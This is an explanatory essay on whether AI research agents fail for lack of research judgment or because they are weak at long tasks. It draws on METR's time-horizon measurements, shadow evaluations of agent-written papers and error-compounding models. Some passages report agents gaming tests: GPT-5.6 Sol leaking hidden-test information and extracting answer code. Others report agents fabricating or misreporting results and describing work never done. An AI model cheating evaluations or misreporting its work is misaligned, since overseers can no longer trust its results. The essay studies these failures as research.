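# Do AI research agents lack research taste, or are they weak at long tasks?

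## Research taste, task length and why a failed project is hard to interpret

An AI research agent is a language model that does research on a computer with little human help. It reads papers, writes and runs code, looks at the results and decides what to do next. Machine learning suits these agents because nearly all of the work takes place on a computer. By late 2026, they often finish well-specified engineering tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They do worse on open-ended projects that last several days, where they often pick a weak direction early and stay with it.

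Researchers disagree about why AI agents fail at research projects. Agents may lack the judgment an experienced scientist uses to decide which questions deserve a month of work. Or their judgment may be reasonable, but they lose track of what they are doing, as they would on any other long task. The project fails either way, so it is hard to tell the cause from the outcome.

A failed project is hard to interpret partly because an agent's results depend on both its language model and its scaffold, the software around the model. A language model on its own only produces text. The scaffold gives it tools, memory and a working loop. The model proposes an action, such as running a script, the scaffold carries it out and returns the output, and the model reads the output and proposes the next action. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tries each new model on a small set of practice tasks,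 picks a suitable scaffold and fixes spurious failures before the real test, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR's scores therefore describe a model and a scaffold together.

The model also has a limited context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once. Several days of code, logs and results can easily exceed it, so many scaffolds use compaction, which replaces the earlier part of the run with a summary that leaves out some details. Suppose an agent tests a promising method with a badly chosen learning rate, gets a poor result, and later keeps only the line "this method did not help". It will then avoid the method. Someone who reads only the second half of the run will think the agent can't recognize a good idea, when it is missing a record of the learning rate it used in the first half.

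### What research taste covers

Research taste is the ability to pick problems worth solving, design informative experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. Its two parts are problem choice (deciding what question or direction to pursue) and experimental taste (deciding what to try next and what a result means, once the problem is fixed).

If a team wants language models to make fewer arithmetic mistakes, deciding to look for the cause in the training data rather than in the network's design is a matter of problem choice. Running a trial on a small model before paying for one on a large model takes experimental taste, as does judging whether a two-point gain is an improvement or noise.

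Execution is the rest of the job: writing and debugging the code, running the experiments and writing up the results. Long-horizon coherence is a separate ability to keep goals, facts and plans consistent over many hours of work. A researcher who has good judgment and works quickly can still forget, a few days later, why she ruled something out.

These terms distinguish abilities, but one activity can use several of them. Debugging, for example, counts as execution, yet a programmer looking for a bug also chooses which possible cause to check first, and that choice resembles experimental taste on a small scale.

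### How METR measures the length of tasks

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how well agents handle long tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines the 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that typically take people two hours, not to how long the model works. METR notes that an agent is typically several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes.

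METR measures a task's length as the geometric mean of the times people take to complete it, counting only successful attempts. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks.

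Then the agents attempt the same tasks. METR now launches six independent runs per task, about a thousand in all, each with a limit on time and on the amount of text the model may process. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* reports around eight runs per task for the earlier measurements. Software and human reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated, and METR rescores those.

The last step is a logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to the results. For a task that takes a human *t* minutes, the curve gives the chance of success as

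P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b·ln *t*)),

where *a* reflects how capable the agent is overall and *b* how steeply its success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length at which P equals one half, which works out as *t*₅₀ = e^(a/b). The 80% horizon is the length at which P equals 0.8, and it is always shorter: dividing *t*₅₀ by 4^(1/b) gives it. An agent whose success falls off gently has a wide gap between the two.

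The 50% success rate is an average over tasks that differ a great deal. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Length clearly matters, but something else also affects whether a model succeeds on tasks of similar length.

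METR also restricts what counts as a long task. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier attempts can understand. The time horizon therefore partly measures long-horizon coherence.

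### The latest figures and their limits

From 2019 through 2025, horizons on software tasks doubled a little less than twice a year. In November 2025, METR estimated the horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a plausible range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reached about 5 hours soon afterwards. Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that its successor, Opus 4.6, came out two and a half months later with a horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, had expected the best model to reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, but within weeks she found that forecast much too conservative.

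Time horizons have since grown faster. METR revised its measurements on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The revision added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on reporting by The Information, reports that on the new figures OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months.

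METR had needed longer tasks for some time. Since May 2026, its chart has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the task suite then in use. The suite has few tasks that long, and according to Cotra, the human completion times for those are more often guesses than measurements. When a model solves nearly every task in the suite, there are hardly any failures to fit the curve to, so a handful of tasks determines where it crosses 50% success. The twelve-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

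Analysts' small decisions also matter more in this range. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) described a mistake in the regularization, a setting that limits how closely the curve follows the data. Correcting it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed older models' horizons less.

Cheating made the estimate far less reliable for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that METR (2026) evaluated in June. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. Sol once hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests, and another time extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any public model it had run on the same scaffold. Under the usual rule, which treats cheating as failure,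 Sol's horizon was 11.3 hours (interval 5 to 40). Counting the same attempts as successes raised it to more than 270 hours. Excluding them removed all the data for several informative long tasks and gave an estimate of 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400). METR considered none of the three estimates robust.

The trend in time horizons is more robust than the individual estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data with the uncertainty in human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. METR may also have hired stronger people for the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested and could change the doubling time too.

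Doubling the time horizon also need not represent the same amount of progress at every length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Difficulty for the AIs hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

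The kind of task matters even more than the statistics for the question of research taste. METR describes the tasks behind its standard chart as self-contained and well-specified, with success criteria that a program can check. Someone else has already chosen the problem and decided what counts as a solution. The measure therefore leaves out problem choice, almost by design, and covers experimental taste only to the extent that a task gives the agent several things to try. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their results drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests on it.

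Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap between such tasks and real work is enormous. At 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found for its own internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. These multiples are somewhat uncertain because Naam converted scores on a general capability index into METR-style horizons instead of using direct METR measurements of the same models. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the companies' internal tasks may have been impossible. Even if the multiples were several times too high, the gap would still be large. Real research is vaguer than a benchmark task, relies more on background knowledge and gives slower feedback. These differences would make it harder both for an agent with poor judgment and for one that is weak at long tasks, so the gap doesn't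 show which problem agents have.

### Two agents with the same score

METR suggested a reason why length predicts failure so well in the blog post accompanying its paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Agents often seem to struggle with stringing together long sequences of actions more than they lack the skills or knowledge for single steps. If so, a research project of several days should go badly for that reason alone, even for an agent with excellent taste. Long-task weakness is then a confound for anyone who studies taste, because it could cause the same failures as poor taste.

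Suppose a project succeeds only when the agent picks a good direction and then carries it out properly. The success rate is then the chance of picking a good direction multiplied by the chance of executing it well. A weak chooser that picks a good direction 25% of the time and executes 80% of the good ones succeeds in 0.25 × 0.80 = 20% of its projects. The success rate is also 20% for a weak executor that picks well 80% of the time but executes only 25% of its good directions.

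| In 100 projects | Weak chooser | Weak executor |
|---|---|---|
| Good directions chosen | 25 | 80 |
| Successful projects | 20 | 20 |
| Failures after a bad choice | 75 | 20 |
| Failures after a good choice | 5 | 60 |
| Successes if a person supplies a good direction every time | 80 | 25 |

An end-to-end evaluation, which scores only the final product of a whole project, gives both agents 20%. This score combines how often an agent chooses a good direction with how often it executes a good direction successfully, so any two rates with the same product give the same score. For example, an agent that chooses well 40% of the time and executes half of the good directions also scores 20%. Running more projects would make the score more precise but wouldn't help tell the agents apart. An evaluator can do that only by evaluating part of the project separately, for instance by giving the agents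 a good direction, as in the last row of the table.

The example treats choice and execution as separate events, but in real projects a failure of one can look like a failure of the other. An agent may start on an excellent idea, introduce a bug, see a null result and abandon the idea. The record then contains a bad decision, though the bug caused it. An agent may also choose a direction that needs far more engineering than the time allows. The project ends in broken code and looks like a failure of execution, when a better researcher would never have started it. Reading the logs helps, but only if the reader traces the mistakes back to the first one.

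The execution figure can also reflect two different weaknesses. An agent may execute only 25% of its good directions because it codes badly, or because it codes well but loses track of the plan on the second day. Only losing track of the plan is strictly a long-task weakness, because a shorter project would prevent it but wouldn't improve bad code.

### Why the difference matters

The two diagnoses lead to different forecasts. If agents fail at research because they are weak at long tasks in general, the problem should shrink as time horizons grow, and horizons have been doubling several times a year. If they specifically lack judgment, it could still limit their success as horizons grow. In the example, if execution rose to 100% and choice stayed the same, the weak executor would go from 20 successes in 100 projects to 80, while the weak chooser would go from 20 to only 25.

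Judgment might lag because it is harder to train. Much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. This works well when a computer can check the answer, for example by testing code within seconds. It is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Newsroom America, summarizing an article in MIT Technology Review, gives the example of choosing a new research direction. It may take months to find out whether a research program was worth starting, and people may still disagree afterwards.

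METR's November update contained some tasks of this kind. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. Both results are consistent with a specific lack of judgment. Designing an evaluation takes a lot of work, however, so a useless design may come from a poor idea or from poor execution. Rating an argument is a short task, so weakness at long tasks is a less likely explanation, but skill at philosophy may be a poor guide to skill at choosing machine-learning experiments.

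A laboratory could partly make up for an agent's weak judgment by starting more projects, since agents are cheap enough to run many times. If each project had an independent 20% chance of success, ten of them would produce at least one success about 89% of the time. But an agent with a consistent bias would probably choose much the same weak direction in all ten, so the projects would not be independent. Someone would also need taste to recognize a good result among the failures. Experiments on large models use a lot of computing power too, so wasted projects are expensive even when the agent's own labor costs little.

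If an agent is bad at choosing research directions, a laboratory would do best to have people choose them and let the agent carry them out. Progress would then depend on how many good directions those people could supply. If the agent is instead bad at carrying out long projects, this arrangement would help little, and the laboratory would do better to split projects into shorter pieces, improve the agent's memory, or wait for the next model.

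## The view that agents lack research judgment

Some researchers think that AI agents have become good at the engineering in a research project, but fail because they are bad at deciding what is worth doing. Anthropic holds a version of this view. In its June 2026 report *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic says it is delegating a growing share of AI development to its Claude models, but concedes that "large performance gaps" remain in Claude's judgment in choosing engineering and research goals (quoted in the blog post *The Judgment Problem*).

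*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) offers much more detailed evidence. The Princeton-led team gave AI agents the research questions of two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. The agents did the engineering almost entirely on their own, but the graders firmly rejected both papers the agents wrote.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, explain why this matters for the pace of AI progress. By Amdahl's law, the parts of a process that don't get faster limit how much the whole process can speed up. If coding and experiments take half of a project's time and agents do them a hundred times faster, the project goes only about twice as fast, because the other half takes as long as before. Kapoor and Narayanan expect rapid progress on work with a clear measure of success,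 such as making models more efficient, but they don't expect this alone to cause explosive progress.

### How the shadow evaluations worked

Kirgis and colleagues call their method a shadow evaluation because the agent works on the same question as the original researchers without seeing their paper. They see weaknesses in the two usual ways of testing AI research agents. Benchmarks with automatic scores leave out open-ended work. Blind peer review covers it but is noisy. When NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two committees review the same papers, the results suggested that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected if reviewed again. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and mention only those that are accepted.

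The first question came from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute. Language models show stable patterns of behavior, called personas. The agent had to find out whether it could break these down into separate traits and control each one by changing the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. It also had to test whether the traits could be combined, and whether changing them affected some behavior it had not trained for.

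The second question, from a group at the University of Toronto, was about TabPFN and similar models, which make predictions from tables of data such as medical or financial records. Their accuracy can fall unnoticed when new data differ from the examples the models were given. The agent had to design a method that raises an alarm when accuracy falls, but not when the data change harmlessly. The method had to work without the correct answers for the new data and use a property specific to this kind of model.

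The questions contained no hints about promising approaches, so the agents had to choose a direction within each question, but not the question itself. In Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), the Chinese text of a news story from *Nature*, Kapoor says that the team did not assess research taste, by which he means deciding what to study. The experiment did test a large part of research taste in the broader sense, including all of experimental taste.

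Both agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold. Each had six days, $3,000 of credit for running the model, additional credit for renting GPUs, and full use of a computer and the web. Each agent could check its remaining time and money and hand work to subagents, which are copies of the model with their own context windows. One subagent acted as a reviewer and saw only the finished paper and a NeurIPS review form. The agents could also send drafts to three outside AI reviewing tools.

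The team had already made two pilot runs with the model's extended reasoning turned off. Those agents explored too little before committing to an approach, so for the main runs the team barred writing in the first 48 hours unless a subagent judged the exploration sufficient. People intervened three times during the main runs: to patch a bug in OpenClaw, to extend the deadline from five days to six, and to ask for a more readable rewrite.

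### Good engineering and poor research

The authors graded the papers as if reviewing for a major conference.

| Criterion | Personas paper | TabPFN paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 (reject) | 1 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

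David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, called its experiments and methods "bizarre, and hard to understand". The agent studied five traits, such as cheerfulness and formality, with no principled reason for choosing them. It measured each trait mainly by counting how many of the model's words appeared on a list for that trait. Africa pointed out that this could be circular, because a model trained on cheerful text will use more cheerful words whether or not its persona has changed in any deeper way.

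The TabPFN agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none gave a useful alarm, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, the reviewer, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The agent then proposed an alarm that used only the model's predictions. Nguyen considered this alarm a copy of earlier work. It beat two published methods on artificially altered data, but its score fell from 0.76 to 0.60 on data that had really shifted, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

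Both reviewers were impressed by the literature reviews and by how smoothly the agents ran experiments over hundreds of hours of processor time. When four rented machines kept crashing because of a missing system directory, the TabPFN agent found the cause and fixed it. Subagents made up or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught every case. Before the runs, the team surveyed twelve collaborators. Nearly all who answered the question expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it could not resolve, but neither agent did.

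The agents kept a complicated engineering project running for six days, which is strong evidence against the simplest long-task explanation, that agents break down whenever a job lasts for days. In an earlier experiment by much the same team, a similar agent built and released an iPhone app on its own.

Opus 4.8 also does much better research when a benchmark defines success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used Opus 4.8 agents to reduce faults such as deception in other models. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a method, trained a model for about 30 minutes and used the benchmark scores to improve the method. The best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours. The model evidently has some experimental taste, at least when it gets frequent scores on whether an idea is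 working. But frequent scores also reduce the need to keep a plan in mind for days, so either a lack of taste or weakness at long tasks could explain why it did worse in the shadow evaluations.

### The five failures

The team spent over a hundred hours analyzing the agents' logs and identified five recurring failures, three of which concern research decisions. The agents misjudged what a publishable paper requires, and settled for hand-picked or synthetic data that could not support their conclusions. When a research design turned out to be weak, they responded uncreatively, usually by claiming less instead of building a better test. They also did not backtrack effectively, because they reran experiments and added checks but never abandoned a whole approach and started again.

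The remaining failures, poor awareness of resources and instruction drift, look more like weaknesses that any long task could expose. Both agents left more than half of their model credit unspent. They acknowledged the rules about exploration early on and later ignored them. Both papers ran onto a tenth page despite a nine-page limit, and one agent never used the paid review the team had given it. Kirgis and colleagues attribute the drift partly to compaction, which made it harder for the agents to use their original instructions. Their study is therefore evidence of poor long-horizon coherence as well as poor judgment, and the question is which did more to spoil the papers.

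### The argument from early commitment

In the shadow evaluations, the agents made their serious mistakes early, which suggests that poor judgment contributed more to their failures than weakness at long tasks. If they had failed because they gradually lost track of a long project, the serious mistakes should have come later.

The personas agent planned to compare three methods and set aside about 42 hours for exploration. It quickly tested the first method, saw some basic positive results, dropped the other two, and finished exploring after five hours. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within fourteen hours, with more than 100 hours left before the original deadline. It then began to argue that no alarm of the required kind could exist, and never changed its approach again. Both agents had given up their most ambitious targets within ten hours.

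One agent settled on a method because of an early success, and the other gave up on six because of early failures. Both treated a small first experiment as conclusive. Kirgis and colleagues describe many of these experiments as underpowered, or too small to reliably detect a real effect. If an experiment has only a 30% chance of detecting a real effect, an agent that tests each idea once will discard 70% of its good ones. The agents also tested their most ambitious hypotheses first, so each hasty rejection left them with less interesting ones.

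In his review, however, Nguyen wrote that in his experience the signals the TabPFN agent had tried don't work. The agent was therefore probably right to drop them, even if its evidence was thin. Its worse mistake was to conclude from six failures that nothing else could work, and to stop looking. That is still a failure of experimental taste, but a different one from discarding a good idea.

The agents did not stop looking because they ran out of money. The personas agent had used just over a third of its model credit and the TabPFN agent about 40%, which left each with at least $1,700. One of them declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. The team suspects that models, which learn from human writing, misjudge how much an agent can do in an hour. If so, stopping early is weaker evidence of poor research judgment,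 because even an agent with excellent taste could wrongly conclude that seven hours was too short for another experiment.

A defender of the long-task explanation can also reply that five hours isn't early for an agent. Agents work several times faster than people, so by then the personas agent may have produced more than a day's worth of human work. Its context window could have filled many times, and one of the summaries could have omitted the reasons for comparing three methods.

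Kirgis and colleagues don't report how many compactions happened before either agent committed itself. The closest evidence comes from the OpenClaw bug, which crashed sessions. The team's patch restarted the agent with a short summary of the error and a pointer to its project files, so the agent lost some of its context each time. This happened 14 times in the TabPFN run and five times in the personas run. The team found that the two runs didn't differ in their failures or the quality of their papers, and concluded that the resets had not mattered much.

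Two runs on different questions can't establish that. Both runs had resets, and both papers scored so low that any further damage would have been hard to see. The run with more resets got the lower score, although a single point means little. The number of resets is more useful for judging the early decisions. If five resets were spread evenly over six days, they would come about 29 hours apart, so the personas agent would probably have settled on its method before the first one. The TabPFN agent would have had one or two by the time it rejected its last approach. The actual times may have been different, and the agents would also have gone through ordinary compactions.

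The agents' specific errors are more informative than the number of resets. Lost context could easily explain why an agent abandons a 42-hour plan, but it explains less well why an agent tests an important hypothesis on a small, hand-made dataset. An agent needs to know the hypothesis and the data to see that such a test is too weak, and both fit easily into a context window. To settle the matter, researchers could give a fresh copy of the model the complete record up to the point where the agent committed to a choice, and see whether it makes the same choice. Kirgis and colleagues did not do this.

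They repeated the TabPFN experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the company's own scaffold, Codex. The scaffold put nearly all the instructions in one file, which the agent reread every turn, so compaction is unlikely to have erased them. Whenever the agent stopped early, another copy of the model reviewed the agent's paper and the scaffold sent the agent back to work. The experiments were again too small and the agent's paper again offered no new contribution, which is evidence that forgotten instructions were not the main cause.

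But GPT-5.6 Sol spent most of its $3,000 testing hypotheses before it began to scale up a candidate solution. It ran out of credit after just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left and only a few hundred dollars spent on writing. It also found and used a dataset with a real-world shift, whereas the Opus agents relied almost entirely on artificial shifts. Early commitment is therefore a pattern in two runs of one model, and a second model failed after exploring for much longer. All three runs had weak experiments. The paper gives the authors' scores only for the Opus runs, so the verdict on GPT-5.6 Sol relies on the team's own assessment.

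### Finding flaws without repairing them

The agents often accurately identified the flaws in their own papers. Over fifteen rounds of revision, the reviewing subagent never recommended acceptance, and its final reviews contained many of the experts' main objections. Nguyen complained of proof by example, and the subagent likewise wrote that "a null over six hand-designed statistics does not establish no advantage". It also described the traits that Africa found hand-picked as "the friendliest possible case".

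The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims until their papers were honest but contained little of substance. Africa observed that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". One exception was the personas agent, which ran the stronger experiments a reviewer had asked for after scoring its paper 3 out of 10. It later compared its method with a rival on an equal training budget and overturned its main claim. When the team extended the deadline, the agent spent nine hours testing a new method, which failed. It was willing to run demanding experiments that could prove it wrong, but it could not turn the results into a better project.

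*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a similar imbalance in a much larger experiment, in which 936 agents from 35 laboratories wrote studies and reviewed each other's work for twelve weeks. The agents checked work reliably when they ran the code, but they produced few new ideas. In the laboratory that started the project, 20 of the 62 agents openly corrected their own claims before publishing them. Agents can usually check whether a number is right by rerunning code, but they have no similarly simple way to tell which new idea to try.

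The shadow evaluations leave some doubt about how well the agents could recognize flaws. The reviewing subagent rejected two bad papers, but the team had no good paper to test it on, so it might have rejected a good one too. It was also too generous, mostly giving a "weak reject" to papers that the experts rejected outright. It listed fatal problems next to trivial ones, so the main agent gave them similar weight. An agent that can't tell which criticisms matter most still lacks an important part of research taste. Both agents also overvalued favorable early reviews from the most lenient outside tool.

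The team disagrees about why the agents could not repair their papers. Some members blame a lack of creativity, some blame faulty reasoning, and others suspect epistemic lock-in, in which later evidence no longer changes an early conclusion. An agent that lacks creativity should do badly even when it first sees a problem. Lock-in could build up during a project, because the agent keeps reading its own earlier conclusions when it decides what to do next. It would then be a weakness at long tasks, although it would look like bad judgment to an outside observer.

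The setup makes these explanations hard to separate. The subagent that found the flaws started with an empty context window and saw only the paper, while the agent that failed to repair them had already worked on the project for days. The gap between finding and repairing flaws may therefore exist partly because the subagent was new to the project and the main agent was invested in it. The main agents could have asked a fresh subagent to redesign the project without telling it about the failed approaches, but they rarely used subagents to start over.

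If an overfull context window had caused the TabPFN agent's lock-in, each of the 14 OpenClaw resets should have given it a chance to reconsider, but it continued on the same path every time. This is only weak evidence against that explanation, because each reset also pointed the agent back to its project files, which contained the conclusions it would have needed to question.

### How far two rejected papers can support the view

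The design may have encouraged some of the behavior the reviewers criticized. The agents had to produce a paper and could not report that they had found nothing worth publishing. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement may have pushed the TabPFN agent toward a negative result, although the agent had enough time and money left to try something else first.

The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had spent months answering the same questions in their own way. Africa noted in an aside that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", which criticizes the agent's approach for being different as much as for being bad. The reviewers were coauthors of the study, and one member of the core team had helped write the original TabPFN paper. These ties could easily lower a borderline paper's score by a point or two, but they are unlikely to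 explain a score of 1 out of 6, especially since the reviewers gave specific reasons and the agents' own reviewer raised many of the same objections.

The team's interpretation of the logs is more open to bias than the scores are. Some of its leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into runaway superintelligence. In the survey before the runs, seven of the twelve collaborators predicted that if the agents failed, the cause would be creativity and judgment, and only one named execution. The team admits it may have more readily noticed failures that fit its expectations. It has released its reviews and survey responses so others can check, but withheld the logs of one run because the original paper was not yet public.

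Cong Lu, who helped create AI Scientist, an earlier system that writes research papers, puts more of the blame on the scaffold. According to Huxiu, he thinks tighter constraints could easily have solved some of the problems. Asked whether a stronger scaffold could have prevented a failure, three of the surveyed collaborators said yes, eight said maybe and one said no. A scaffold could certainly enforce a page limit or a minimum period of exploration, but it is less clear that it could make an agent choose better data. After the pilot runs, the team asked Claude Fable 5, a stronger model, to fix the scaffold. Fable made sweeping changes based on a single example, much the same error that the research agents made.

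Two questions are too few to tell how often agents would fail in these ways. *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) reports a larger test in which nine agents each wrote 15 papers in fields such as plasma physics and computational chemistry. Scientists at US national laboratories supplied an unpublished direction for each paper and listed the conditions a good paper would have to meet. None of the 135 papers met them all, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records. The agents did not have to find a promising direction, but most still failed to carry out the work and report it accurately.

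## The view that agents are weak at any long task

Agents may also pick weak research directions because they do everything worse as a job gets longer. On this view, the same agent would forget instructions, misread logs and repeat failed experiments, and it would do just as badly on a long coding project that involved no research. Its judgment on a fresh question could still be good.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that people often mistake failures of execution for failures of reasoning. A model that follows the right method for many steps of a puzzle before going wrong evidently knew the method. A research agent that starts with a sensible plan and ends with a poor paper may likewise have known how to do better.

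### How small errors add up

Much of the case for this view is arithmetic. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and a single mistake ruins the task, it completes an *n*-step task with probability *p*ⁿ. At 99% reliability per step, it completes a 100-step task 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% of the time. If it catches and fixes nine in ten of its errors, only 0.1% of steps leave a lasting error, and the success rate rises to 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 90%.

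Sinha and colleagues use the same formula to calculate how many steps a model can take before its success rate falls to a given level *s*, which is ln(*s*)/ln(*p*). A model that is 99% reliable at each step can take about 69 steps before its chance of success drops to one half, and a model that is 99.9% reliable can take about 693. The second model can therefore do tasks about ten times as long, even though it scores only slightly higher on a short test.

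Catching nine errors in ten is optimistic. *When to Intervene?* (2026) found that agents recovered from 71.9% of their own errors on average in successful runs and 37.8% in unsuccessful ones. With one error per 100 steps, these recovery rates would give success rates of about 75% and 54% over 100 steps. Some runs may have had easier errors, which would raise both recovery and success. Agents that had already recovered from one error fixed 76% of later errors of the same type but only 47.5% of those of a different type, which is a bad sign for research, where many problems are new.

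Success on coding tasks with several dependent repairs declines much as the formula predicts. In *ProgramDistill* (2026), a benchmark built from web apps, the average success rate of nine models fell from 83.4% at depth 1 to 23.1% at depth 8. If each level had an independent 83.4% chance of success, the success rate over eight levels would be 0.834⁸ ≈ 23.4%. The match is partly luck, because nine models of different strength don't share one success rate. Longer contexts alone can't explain the decline, since context length changed little beyond depth 4 while success kept falling.

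### The half-life model

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to METR's data. Ord, a researcher at Oxford, measured a task by the time it takes a person instead of counting steps. He assumed a constant hazard rate, meaning that an agent that hasn't failed yet is equally likely to fail in each further minute of the task. Success then declines like a radioactive substance:

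success = 2^(−*t*/*h*),

where *t* is the length of the task and *h* is the agent's half-life, which is the same as its 50% time horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent that has a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has only a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

An agent with a half-life of 16 hours has an 80% horizon of 16 × log₂(1/0.8), or about 5 hours. It would succeed at a project that takes a person 120 hours, or three working weeks, only 2^(−7.5) ≈ 0.6% of the time. It would therefore be very useful for a day's work but almost useless for a research project.

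METR's logistic curve, 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*), falls much more slowly than an exponential once *t* is well above *h*, so it predicts higher success rates on long tasks. Ord judged that the two curves fitted METR's 2025 data about equally well, though he made no formal comparison. He preferred the exponential because it is simpler and has an obvious explanation, namely that a long task is a chain of subtasks and failing any of them fails the whole task.

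Ord changed his mind in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted a reanalysis of METR's data that used a Weibull curve, success = 2^(−(*t*/*h*)^*k*). This is the half-life model when *k* is 1, and a *k* below 1 means that the hazard falls as the task goes on. Every AI model had a *k* below 1, typically about 0.6, and humans had a *k* of about 0.37.

The choice of curve makes a large difference for long projects. Each row below assumes a 50% horizon of 16 hours. The logistic row uses *b* = 1, which roughly matches METR's results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose 80% horizon was a quarter of its 50% horizon.

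| Curve | 80% horizon | Success on a 32-hour task | Success on a 120-hour project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 5.2 hours | 25% | 0.6% |
| Logistic, *b* = 1 | 4 hours | 33% | 12% |
| Weibull, *k* = 0.6 (typical AI) | 2.4 hours | 35% | 10% |
| Weibull, *k* = 0.37 (humans) | 45 minutes | 41% | 23% |

An agent therefore has almost no chance of completing a three-week project under the half-life model, but would succeed about one time in ten under either of the two main alternatives. METR has too few tasks of this length to show which model is right.

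The falling hazard might mean that agents become less likely to fail once they are well into a task, perhaps because they correct some of their errors. But it could also come from averaging over different tasks. Ord pointed out in his 2025 essay that if some tasks are easier per minute than others, the average hazard falls with length even when each task's hazard is constant.

Tasks do seem to differ in this way. If GPT-5 failed because of random slips at a constant rate, all six runs would end the same way on fewer than one in ten tasks near its horizon. METR found that all six did on about two thirds of such tasks. This is a serious problem for any explanation that relies on compounding alone, because something more stable than bad luck must decide many of the outcomes, such as whether the task needs a skill the model lacks.

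*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) found the opposite trend within single runs. On artificial tasks such as tracking account balances, models got 58% of steps right in the first third of a long run and 44% in the last third. This doesn't contradict Ord, who compared tasks of different lengths rather than the early and late parts of one run. The nine models tested, including Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3, were also old and weak by 2026 standards.

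### How a long run could damage a choice of direction

Compounding explains why long tasks fail but not why an agent would choose the wrong experiment. The length of a run can explain that choice only if it affects the agent's decisions. Researchers have studied four ways this could happen.

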